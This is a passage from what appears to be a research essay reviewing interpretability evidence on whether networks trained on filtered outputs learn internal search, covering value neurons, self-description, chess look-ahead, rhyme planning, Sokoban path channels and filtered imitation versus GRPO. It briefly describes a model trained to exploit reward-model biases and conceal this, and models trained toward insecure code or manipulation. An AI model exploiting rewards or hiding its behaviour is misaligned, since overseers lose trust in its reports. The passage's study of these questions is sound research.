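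Xu and colleagues studied a signal that comes closer to this. Besides *value neurons*, whose activity predicts eventual success, they found neurons that track how the chance of success changes from one paragraph of reasoning to the next. To measure the change, they sampled several completions from the end of each paragraph and compared the success rates. In their examples, one neuron's activity peaked when the model took a decisive step, and another's dipped when the model made a logical error. But the probe reads this activity after the model has written the paragraph, and an imitator needs the information before it chooses the next token. Xu and colleagues also used the signal to guide a search among candidate solutions. Code outside the network ran that search, so the experiment shows that the signal is useful for choosing among solutions but doesn't show that the network uses it that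 way.

Xu and colleagues tested whether value neurons matter to the network by setting the neurons' activity to zero in a seven-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning rather than by imitation of filtered outputs. They zeroed value neurons in one layer at a time, removing 1 percent of that layer's units. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent across the four layers tested, and to 1.2 percent for one of them. Zeroing the same number of random units left accuracy at 74.6 percent.

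When Xu and colleagues zeroed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy fell much more on reasoning than on recalling facts. The table gives the percent accuracy before and after.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

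Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different samples might pick out different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with units whose activity is unusually large. Removing very large activity could disrupt a network whatever information it carries. Removing units chosen by another standard method, which takes the size of their activity into account, did less damage, reducing average accuracy to 65.8 percent.

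The difference between reasoning and recall could also arise because reasoning tasks usually need long answers, which give small disruptions more chances to ruin them. If the damage caused a fatal error on one token in 1,000, a 10-token answer would avoid such an error 99 percent of the time, but a 700-token answer only about half the time. Zeroing the neurons shows that the network depends on them, but not what it uses them for. A more convincing test would raise or lower the represented value slightly and check whether the model's choices changed in the predicted direction.

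### Whether the signal matches the filter's criterion

A general signal of success would not be enough to tell whether developers had filtered summaries for brevity or for accuracy. Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing for a particular criterion by training 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to prefer a different word. Each copy learned to pick its preferred word from a list of four or five. The preferred word had the highest value in 21 percent of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2 percent after. The increase appeared in 44 of the 50 copies and carried over to ordinary sentences, where the preferred word's value rose about 25 times as much as that of control words.

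The preferred word also affected unrelated work. When Jiang and colleagues told the copies to use it in function and variable names, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they had when steered toward high value. Control words did not have this effect. An arbitrary criterion had become connected to a general signal of confidence.

Jiang and colleagues trained these copies with direct preference optimization, which shows the network a preferred and a rejected output and trains it to favour the preferred one. The copies therefore did not learn by imitating filtered outputs.

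In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning, which has the same form as training on selected outputs. They trained one model on correct answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K and another on correct answers to science questions from ARC-Challenge. The internal value of correct answers rose on held-out questions from the benchmark used in training, but not on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark that neither model had trained on. A general preference for correct mathematics should have produced some increase there too. The training answers came from the benchmarks, not from filtering the model's own outputs. The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained on incorrect answers in the same style, so it is hard to tell whether the value rose because the answers were correct or because they looked familiar.

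Asking a model about its training is another way to find out whether it represents the criterion. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options in many scenarios, without labelling any option as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Training only on risky choices amounts to applying a simple filter, and the models could name what those choices had in common.

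In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a simple mechanism behind this ability. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by adding a small trainable component to one layer. The component added nearly the same vector to the network's activity whatever the text was about, even the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single fixed vector directly worked at least as well. In a copy trained to make safe choices, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

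A fixed vector is the same for every option, so it cannot evaluate them. It shifts the network toward a concept, which the network's existing computations then apply both when it makes choices and when it answers questions about itself. A model that can name the property selected for has therefore learned something about the criterion, but not necessarily a new way to measure it.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to models trained to write insecure code and to models trained to manipulate someone into saying a particular word. Models with one very small trained component correctly described their trained behaviour in 100 percent of answers for risk, 85 percent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 percent for two versions of the word game. The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated,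 and using one in place of the other gave correct descriptions only 10 to 22 percent of the time. These models seem to represent each criterion separately, with no shared representation of "what I was trained to do". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such self-descriptions are at least partly introspective, since they also occur when a single vector produces the risky behaviour.

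In the most detailed test, *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each of whom makes a different kind of choice, such as between two condos. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers assigned each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher score, calculated as the weighted sum of its attributes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights.

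On new pairs of options, the models' choices implied weights that closely matched the hidden ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. When the models were asked how much weight they gave each attribute, their reported weights correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, these correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos could not explain the result. Training the models to report their weights for half of the characters raised the correlations on the other half to about 0.75.

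This setup is best-of-2 with a known score, except that both candidates appear in the prompt. The models learned an arbitrary criterion from the winners well enough to apply it to new cases. But their prompts also included the losing candidates, while a distilled policy is trained only on winners and has to infer the criterion from how those winners differ from the base policy's usual output. The models also only had to choose between two finished options, and a model could learn to do that without using the same score to guide what it writes.

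Models are usually worse at describing themselves than these experiments suggest. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models, each to show a particular behaviour. For most types of behaviour, they told a model to behave that way, kept the outputs that a second model judged to show the behaviour, and trained on those. The training outputs were filtered, but the instruction produced most of their difference from ordinary outputs, and the filter mainly removed failures. In three sizes of the Qwen3 model, fewer than 10 percent of unaided self-descriptions named the trained behaviour.

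Shenoy and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make the models report their behaviours. It raised the share to 37.7 percent in the smallest model and 77.3 percent in the largest. Adding just a single vector more than doubled the unaided rate in the largest model, which suggests that the models already contained the information but rarely expressed it. The adapter also produces many false reports, often of behaviours from its own training data, so its reports need checking by other means.

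One test case concerns the difference between a criterion and the habits it rewards. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a network that scores outputs, and to conceal this. Across 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 trained behaviours with the adapter and two without it. The answers never mentioned that the purpose of these behaviours was to get high reward-model scores. The model may have learned the behaviours without a common objective. But this omission is weak evidence for that, because the adapter had been trained to name only one behaviour per model, and the model's own training had discouraged disclosure.

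*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models generally lack self-knowledge and notes that nothing in their training selects for accurate self-description. It finds that models agree with statements about themselves at similar rates, even though the more distinctive parts of their behaviour hardly correlate. A distilled policy's claim that it tries to write correct code would therefore reveal little about it, because almost any chat model would say the same.

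### From confidence to choice

A network that used the value axis to choose among candidates should usually choose the one with the highest value. The models that Jiang and colleagues trained to prefer a word picked that word in 88 percent of trials, but it had the highest value in only 36.2 percent. So in at least half of the trials, they chose it even though another word had a higher value on the axis.

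Jiang and colleagues also tested this by steering the network's activity on one of the options in the user's list toward high value before the model began its answer. This did not make the model choose that option more often. The model chose it about 38 percent of the time without steering and less often with strong steering in either direction. Training had also barely changed the preferred word's value in the user's text, where that word ranked highest in 19.3 percent of trials before training and 20.2 percent after. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is already writing, not how desirable an option is.

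Jiang and colleagues found a second direction, which behaved differently, by comparing whole paragraphs written after the first positive feedback with the paragraph that had earned that feedback. Steering an option along this *boundary axis* made the model choose it 44.1 percent of the time, up from 37.7 percent. Training also made the preferred word rank highest on this axis more often, both in the user's text and in the model's answer. They interpret the axis as a general measure of how good something is, or how likely it is to earn approval.

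The boundary axis is better evidence for a represented objective than the value axis, because it affects which option the model selects. The effect is modest, about six percentage points over ten words, and the user had already listed the options. Steering can also make an option more likely without the model comparing the options, for example by making its word more prominent. The experiment doesn't show whether the model ever generates and compares its own candidates. Evidence that some networks look ahead is relevant, but a network can represent a future move without scoring it against others.

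A confidence signal could still improve outputs without any such comparison. If the signal drops after a weak step, the model may write "Wait" and try another approach, which gives it another chance to succeed. Developers who filter complete texts would then keep more of the texts in which the signal led to a useful correction. This would be control in Demski's sense, as with a thermostat.

None of these studies isolates the effect of filtering. Doing so would require training two copies of the same base policy, one on outputs selected by a known score and the other on the same number of outputs chosen at random for the same prompts. If a probe could read the score equally well from both copies, the representation would most likely come from the base policy or from fine-tuning in general. If the probe could read it better from the first copy, filtering would have strengthened the representation.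 Researchers could then intervene on the representation in both copies to test whether filtering also made the network rely on it more.

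## Whether trained networks compare candidates or look ahead

A distilled policy that represents the filter's criterion performs internal search only if it also compares alternatives. Researchers have looked for such comparisons in a chess network trained on the results of a tree search, in language models trained to predict text, and in networks that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The chess network's training is the closest to imitation of selected outputs, but the clearest evidence of search comes from the Sokoban networks, whose training is the least similar.

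### A chess network that copies a tree search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. During these games, its network suggests moves and a tree search explores what could follow, returning most often to the moves that turn out well. Developers then train a network to predict each move's share of the search's visits. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) calls this supervised distillation because the network only imitates recorded search results.

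Best-of-n distillation works in much the same way, but Leela's training data contains more information. It includes visit counts for all the moves that the search tried, whereas a filtered dataset contains only the selected outputs. Leela's developers also train the same layers to predict each game's result, which gives the network direct training in evaluating positions. A network that only imitates filtered outputs gets no such training.

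In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network without its tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that represents each of the 64 squares separately, so researchers can find which squares hold information about a move. The team used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In many of them, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player wins with a follow-up. The paper counts each side's turn as one move, so the follow-up is the third move.

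Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, in a way that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position and replaced its activity on one square with activity from the altered position. In layer 10, replacing the activity on the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The average reduction was only 0.55 when they used the most influential square in each puzzle among those with no obvious role in the choice.

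They also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often linked the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting this one link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

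Together these experiments show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, so the results don't show how often the network does this in ordinary games.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar effects for the fifth move and weaker ones for the seventh. The attention head from the earlier study also carried information back from these later moves. It responded to certain patterns, such as an opponent capturing on the square the player had just moved to, wherever they occurred in the sequence. This suggests a reusable mechanism that works only for some kinds of sequence.

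### Whether the chess network weighs alternatives

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with two good continuations, where the network gave each continuation's first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the network's activity on the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. The probability the network gives a first move therefore depends partly on what could follow it. The increase is weaker evidence that the network compares lines, because move probabilities add up to one, so anything that makes one move less likely makes others more likely. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

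Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network's activity into features that each track something like "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the two likeliest moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7 percent on average. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, switching off a feature for one of the moves changed later features for that move by 67 percent on average, but changed those for the other move by only 2 percent.

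The network thus appears to work on the two moves in parallel and to compare them only when it turns their scores into probabilities. Every language model takes that last step, so it would not count as search by itself. In Leela, however, a move's score can depend on the move's consequences. In one position, White could checkmate by moving the queen to a square that Black's rook did not defend. When Lin and colleagues changed the network's activity to mark that square as defended, the move's probability fell from 29 to 9 percent. This is a basic form of evaluating candidates and choosing between them. But these experiments do not show the network extending a promising line or returning to one it had rejected, as a tree search would.

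The same position also shows that the network's evaluation can be unreliable. Before any intervention, the network gave another move a probability of 36 percent, higher than that of immediate checkmate. After the researchers removed a white pawn that had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 92 percent.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found such failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They read out the move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79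 percent accuracy.

The late layers favoured safer play, which seems to have overridden the network's look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's original tree search on the failed puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93 percent of its visits on average, so the training target did not cause the failures. The network itself also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it had chosen in 97 percent of cases. This comparison required separate runs of the network, and a single run evidently does not reproduce it reliably.

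An earlier layer already favors the winning move, but a general preference for safe moves overrides it in later layers. This looks more like several learned tendencies, including look-ahead, jointly determining the move than like a search for safe moves under a single mesa-objective that differs from the training goal.

The Leela results are also hard to apply to filtered imitation because Leela's training targets were selected by a search over future moves, whereas test suites and best-of-n are only used to evaluate finished outputs. Leela may have learned to look ahead because its targets came from search, or because good chess moves depend on what follows them, however they are selected. A filter that kept only the moves of winning players would also favour moves with good consequences, although much less precisely. The Leela results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations,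 because every network studied learned from tree search.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Rhyming verse is a useful test, even though language models learn mostly from text that nobody has selected with an explicit score. Poets discard lines that don't rhyme, so a finished couplet resembles the output of a filter. To imitate couplets well, a model has to begin the second line with words that can lead to a suitable rhyme.

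In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude completed a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for candidate rhyme words were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word, without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led to "green", although this no longer rhymed. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions in the text.

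The interventions show that the model writes toward the rhyme word it selects, but not how it selects that word from the several candidates active at once. The model may have compared the lines that "rabbit" and "habit" would lead to, or "rabbit" may have had a stronger association with carrots. The "green" experiment comes close to changing an objective, because the model wrote a different line to reach a new ending. However, the researchers supplied that ending rather than a new standard for choosing one.

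Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, base a definition of planning on this kind of evidence. Under their definition, a model plans if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning. Reading a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show planning, since a model that always wrote the same word would pass that test without planning.

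Tests of the definition used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose between "a" and "an", it has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. Switching off features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying those features helped models that had failed. Amplification also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

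This is planning one word ahead, and the results were weaker over longer distances. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half of their couplets, but Hanna and Ameisen found that even they did little to prepare the line for its rhyme. When the researchers steered the models toward a chosen word in ordinary prose, both forward and backward planning appeared and increased with model size, with forward planning increasing faster.

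Other recent work agrees that larger models show more signs of planning but disagrees on how many models use a plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found evidence of planning even in the smallest. Steering a model's activity at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). The result at the last word is weaker evidence of planning, because a model could look back at that word at the end of the second line and choose a rhyme only then.

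Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can read with what the model uses. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word from a model's activity at the line break and at the first word of the second line. If the model plans the rhyme at the line break, the probe should predict it better from there than from the first word. In Gemma 3, the largest advantage of the line break grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. The rhyme word was also easier to read in larger Qwen and Llama models. But when they replaced the activity at the line break, they found that only the largest Gemma model depended on it. Probes alone would therefore have made planning look much more common than it was.

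### A search that can be read from the weights

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets inside a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. It learned by reinforcement learning on 10-by-10 levels, without a search program or examples of good play. It received rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every step.

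The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each laid out like the board. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 of them as *path channels*, which hold the planned route. High activity on a square in a "push right" channel, for example, means the network plans to push a box right when it reaches that square. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the rate of solved levels by 58 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 11 percent.

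Small sets of weights, which the paper calls extension kernels, build the routes. They turn activity on one square into activity on the next, working forward from each box and backward from each target until the two parts meet. Walls produce negative activity. When a route runs into a wall, the kernels pass this negative activity back along it and erase the steps that led there, so another route can develop. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at the wall to be positive in one level, the network failed to backtrack and planned a path through the wall.

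If a box has two possible routes, the channels for the competing directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains active. The researchers tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, a slight initial advantage settled the choice within two steps. When they removed the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network compares candidates, because the researchers found and disabled the mechanism that selects one route. They found similar path channels and extension kernels in four other networks trained from different starting points, and the same pattern of suppression in most of them.

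The network's criterion for choosing between routes differs slightly from the training reward. Each step reduces the reward, so the network should prefer short routes. It usually takes them, but only because they tend to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of its target. The network chose the longer one, whose activity arrived more strongly.

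The search also depends on the size of the training levels. On a 40-by-40 level, activity faded as a route grew, and the network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. It had trained only on small boards, where activity did not have to travel as far. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2 let the plan extend further, and the network solved the level. Larger increases could make the plan chaotic or leave it stuck on a wrong route.

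Thomas Bush and colleagues had already used probes in 2025 to locate plans in this type of network, and had shown that changing the plan changed what the agent did. Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take a different action of their choosing in 86 percent of attempts by editing only the channels for box movements. Both interventions changed the route but not the goal, so neither tested whether the network would find a new solution if researchers changed what it internally treats as the goal.

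Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer. Their case is strong, but it is debatable whether the network represents its objective explicitly, because the same activity both stores a route and measures how promising it is.

Behaviour alone would not have supported such a specific conclusion. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that forage for food and avoid predators. The agents explore a new area and later return directly to places where they found food. A search could produce these routes, but so could memory combined with learned reactions.

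### What carries over to a distilled policy

The table compares the three cases with the parts of internal search.

| | Leela chess networks | Rhyming language models | Sokoban networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | imitation of a tree search's move choices | mainly prediction of text | reinforcement learning |
| Several candidates | yes, several possible moves | yes, several rhyme words in Claude | yes, several routes |
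| Evaluation of candidates | partly, through likely consequences | not shown | yes, dead ends weaken a route |
| Choice by comparison | at the output, with frequent overrides | not shown | yes, routes suppress each other |
| Changeable objective | not tested | only a chosen word, in some models | not tested |

The Leela results weaken the argument that networks without loops cannot search. A single pass through 15 layers is enough to represent several moves and account for some of their consequences. The results also show that imitation can teach look-ahead, which networks trained on correct answers failed to learn in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. A distilled policy could therefore acquire something similar without receiving a score.

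Neither case isolates the effect of imitating outputs chosen by a filter that does not plan, so neither shows that such imitation would teach a network to search. The Sokoban networks learned to search without copying one, so a selector that looks ahead is not always necessary. But reinforcement learning gave them feedback on their own failures, and their recurrent design suits a search that spreads step by step across a board. A distilled policy trains only on successes and usually has a different design.

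The rhyming results are evidence that a base policy may already plan before any filtering. Finding a planned word or function inside a distilled policy would therefore not show that the filter created the ability to plan.

Code also offers far more options than a chess position or a Sokoban board. A network cannot hold every possible patch as a separate candidate, but it might compare a few broad approaches, such as adding a check or changing the function that calls the faulty code. The chess, rhyming and Sokoban experiments did not test this.

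Sandmann and colleagues point out that learned habits could be harder to correct in language models than in Leela. Leela's tree search can discover that an unlikely move is good by exploring what follows it. Training on sampled reasoning with checked answers and best-of-n both depend on the model producing a correct attempt. In one of their puzzles, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 percent. Sixteen independent samples would include a move with that probability 62 percent of the time, so a reliable filter could often correct the mistake. If the probability were 0.1 percent, 16 samples would include the move less than 2 percent of the time, and filtering would usually fail to correct the habit.

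## How policies trained on selected outputs behave on new problems

If a distilled policy has learned a direct mapping from problems to outputs, its gains should fade as problems become harder or less like the training examples. If it has learned to search, its gains should largely carry over to those problems, and it should produce some outputs that the base policy almost never does. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a rich mapping can generalize widely and a weak search can fail on hard problems.

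### Filtered imitation and reinforcement learning on the same prompts

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared filtered imitation with reinforcement learning. Chaudhry trained some copies of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, by rejection-sampling fine-tuning and others by GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO draws a group of outputs for each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Both methods used the same prompts and automatic check, with three training runs per condition.

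Each problem names a range of integers and lists steps such as keeping the even numbers, squaring each one and reporting the median, and the answer is a single integer. Chaudhry had the base policy attempt each problem eight times and called the problem easy if at least six attempts succeeded and hard if at most one did. One training set had 100 easy prompts and another had 100 of mixed difficulty. A third, the curated set, kept the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the base policy had solved at least once but not every time. For filtered imitation, the base policy wrote 192 answers to each prompt, and the network trained on the correct ones.

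The table shows the percentage of new problems answered correctly. The model produced "most likely" answers by picking its most probable token at each step, and "sampled" answers by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. The harder problems use wider ranges of integers and have six to eight steps, compared with two to five in training. The last column covers 100 of the 300 ordinary test problems.

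| Training | Most likely answer | Sampled answer | Most likely answer, harder problems | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 67.3 | 42.5 | 25.0 | 98.0 |
| Filtered imitation, easy prompts | 65.9 | 53.5 | 25.5 | 94.0 |
| Filtered imitation, mixed prompts | 69.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 | 96.3 |
| Filtered imitation, curated prompts | 66.9 | 51.2 | 28.5 | 95.3 |
| Three rounds of filtered imitation, curated prompts | 70.1 | 58.5 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
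| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8 | 76.3 | 31.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7 | 60.3 | 27.0 | 94.0 |

On the curated prompts, filtered imitation barely changed the accuracy of the most likely answer, while GRPO raised it by more than ten points. Filtered imitation did raise the accuracy of sampled answers, from 42.5 percent to between 51.2 and 54.4 percent. But in a single control run, Chaudhry rewarded the model for stating a final answer within the length limit, whether or not it was correct, and this raised sampled accuracy more, to 60.3 percent. Filtered imitation may therefore have taught the network mainly to finish its answers and state them clearly.

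Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The base policy solved 29.0 percent of them, the policies trained by one round of filtered imitation solved between 23.3 and 29.7 percent, and the GRPO policies solved between 40.7 and 58.0 percent. The filtered data contained few hard problems, since they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers to the mixed prompts. A policy that maps problems directly to answers should fail in this way on kinds of problems that are rare in its training data.

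The two methods also weight their data differently. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the number of correct answers that filtered imitation can use is proportional to p. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which gives each correct output a weight of √((1 − p)/p). The correct outputs for a prompt then have a total weight proportional to

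p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)).

This is the same for a prompt that the policy solves one time in eight and one that it solves seven times in eight, but filtered imitation gives the easier prompt seven times as much weight. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per prompt might narrow the gap.

Like the model that Costello and colleagues trained, these policies were far from exact imitators on new problems. The base policy solved 98 percent of the 100-problem subset at least once in 64 attempts, so an exact imitator would have solved at least that share on its first attempt. After one round of filtered imitation, the policies solved only about half of the test problems in a single sampled attempt. They trained on at most 100 prompts, so they may have learned which answers suit those prompts without learning much about how to reach correct answers to other prompts.

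The base policy solved 98 percent of the problems within 64 attempts, leaving only two unsolved, so this is a poor test of whether training leads to solutions that the base policy would never find. None of the trained policies solved more problems in 64 attempts than the base policy did. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which fits the view that selection strengthens existing abilities.

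On the harder problems, filtered imitation gained at most 3.5 points over the base policy. That gain is too small to interpret, since evaluating the same model on a different machine changed this accuracy by up to 5.0 points. GRPO did better, but the length limit cut off between 26 and 48 percent of its answers, which counted as wrong. When Chaudhry doubled the limit for the policies trained on curated prompts, GRPO's lead over filtered imitation grew from 3.0 to 11.5 points.

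These results come from one synthetic task and one small model. Poor tuning of filtered imitation does not explain the result, because Chaudhry tried 27 configurations of it and only one of GRPO, which was taken from earlier work. On the ordinary test problems, GRPO leads by at least six points even if every answer that the limit cut off is counted in favour of filtered imitation. However, GRPO differed from filtered imitation in several ways at once. It learned from failures, drew fresh samples at each of its 300 steps and, on the curated prompts, used a higher learning rate.

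Filtered imitation scored 2.7 points lower when trained on prompts of middling difficulty than when trained on the full mixed set. GRPO in effect selects such prompts, because it learns nothing from a prompt when every output in the group gets the same score. Before training, Chaudhry had predicted that giving filtered imitation the same kind of prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Lu and colleagues (2026) had found that supervised fine-tuning on data selected by difficulty could beat GRPO on unfamiliar inputs, but they worked with models that process images and trained them on ground-truth labels instead of the models' own outputs.

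### Sampling again from the improved policy

Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtered imitation, sampling from the latest policy each time, and closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between filtered imitation and reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may come from extra training steps rather than fresher samples. Other researchers sampled from the current policy throughout training and found a much smaller gap.

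Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew prompts from about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current policy generated four answers to each of 1,024 prompts and was trained only on the correct ones. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 23.6 percent on three benchmarks before this training. Plain repeated filtering raised the average to 52.3 percent, and GRPO raised it to 56.3 percent. A refined form of filtering, which reweights each token to allow for changes in the policy since the sample was drawn and limits how far a single update can move the policy, reached 56.1 percent.

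The refined form learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Training only on successes had quickly made the policy's outputs less varied, so the filter had less to choose from. Xiong and colleagues conclude that failed outputs help keep a policy exploring. They also found that failures can harm training. A simpler reinforcement-learning method improved considerably once they dropped the prompts on which every answer was wrong.

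Developers can also train a policy for use with best-of-n instead of as a replacement for it. Yinlam Chow and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Gemma 2B this way, and the share of competition mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 60 to 67 percent. The policy had learned to mix its best guesses with more unusual ones. This variety helps only if something outside the network selects the best answer, so this training puts less pressure on the network to compare candidates itself.

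GRPO may itself be close to filtered fine-tuning, as *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues. GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit. With a pass/fail reward, its update therefore makes passing outputs more likely and failing outputs less likely, much as filtered fine-tuning would if it also trained against failures. Samineni and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after each kind of training.

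| Training | School mathematics | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning on successes and against failures | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuning on successes only | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning against failures only | 76.0 | 0.0 |

Only the third row is filtered imitation in the sense used here. It scored well below GRPO on Countdown, although in a smaller Qwen model it beat GRPO on that puzzle by six points. The last row is harder to reconcile with the idea that these gains come from imitating good outputs, because training against failures worked as well as the other methods on school mathematics without ever directly making a correct answer more likely.

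All of these methods depend on a base policy that sometimes succeeds. A Llama model with one billion parameters solved none of the Countdown test problems before training, and it still solved none after GRPO or either form of fine-tuning on its successes.

Samineni and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning tends to make answers longer. GRPO spreads an output's penalty evenly over its tokens, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. In their Countdown experiments, wrong answers grew much longer under both methods that trained against failures, but not under fine-tuning on successes alone. Longer written reasoning after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to search in its text.

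*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) claims more broadly that supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning change a model's parameters in essentially the same way. Chaudhry's results are a reason for caution, because the two methods produced policies that differed by about ten points on the same test, and changes that look alike across a whole network can still lead to different behaviour.

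### Longer chains and new combinations

A policy that searches should be able to combine familiar steps in new ways. Researchers have studied this mainly in networks trained by reinforcement learning, so the results are only indirect evidence about distilled policies.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree showing which intermediate results feed into which. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using tree shapes that were new to them. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones and remained weak on trees with most of the operations on the right. A program that tried every combination would find left-heavy and right-heavy solutions equally easily, but a model that writes from left to right may have to commit to the start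 of a right-heavy expression before it has worked out the rest. The models had learned reusable steps, but their uneven results look more like limited lookahead than a thorough search.

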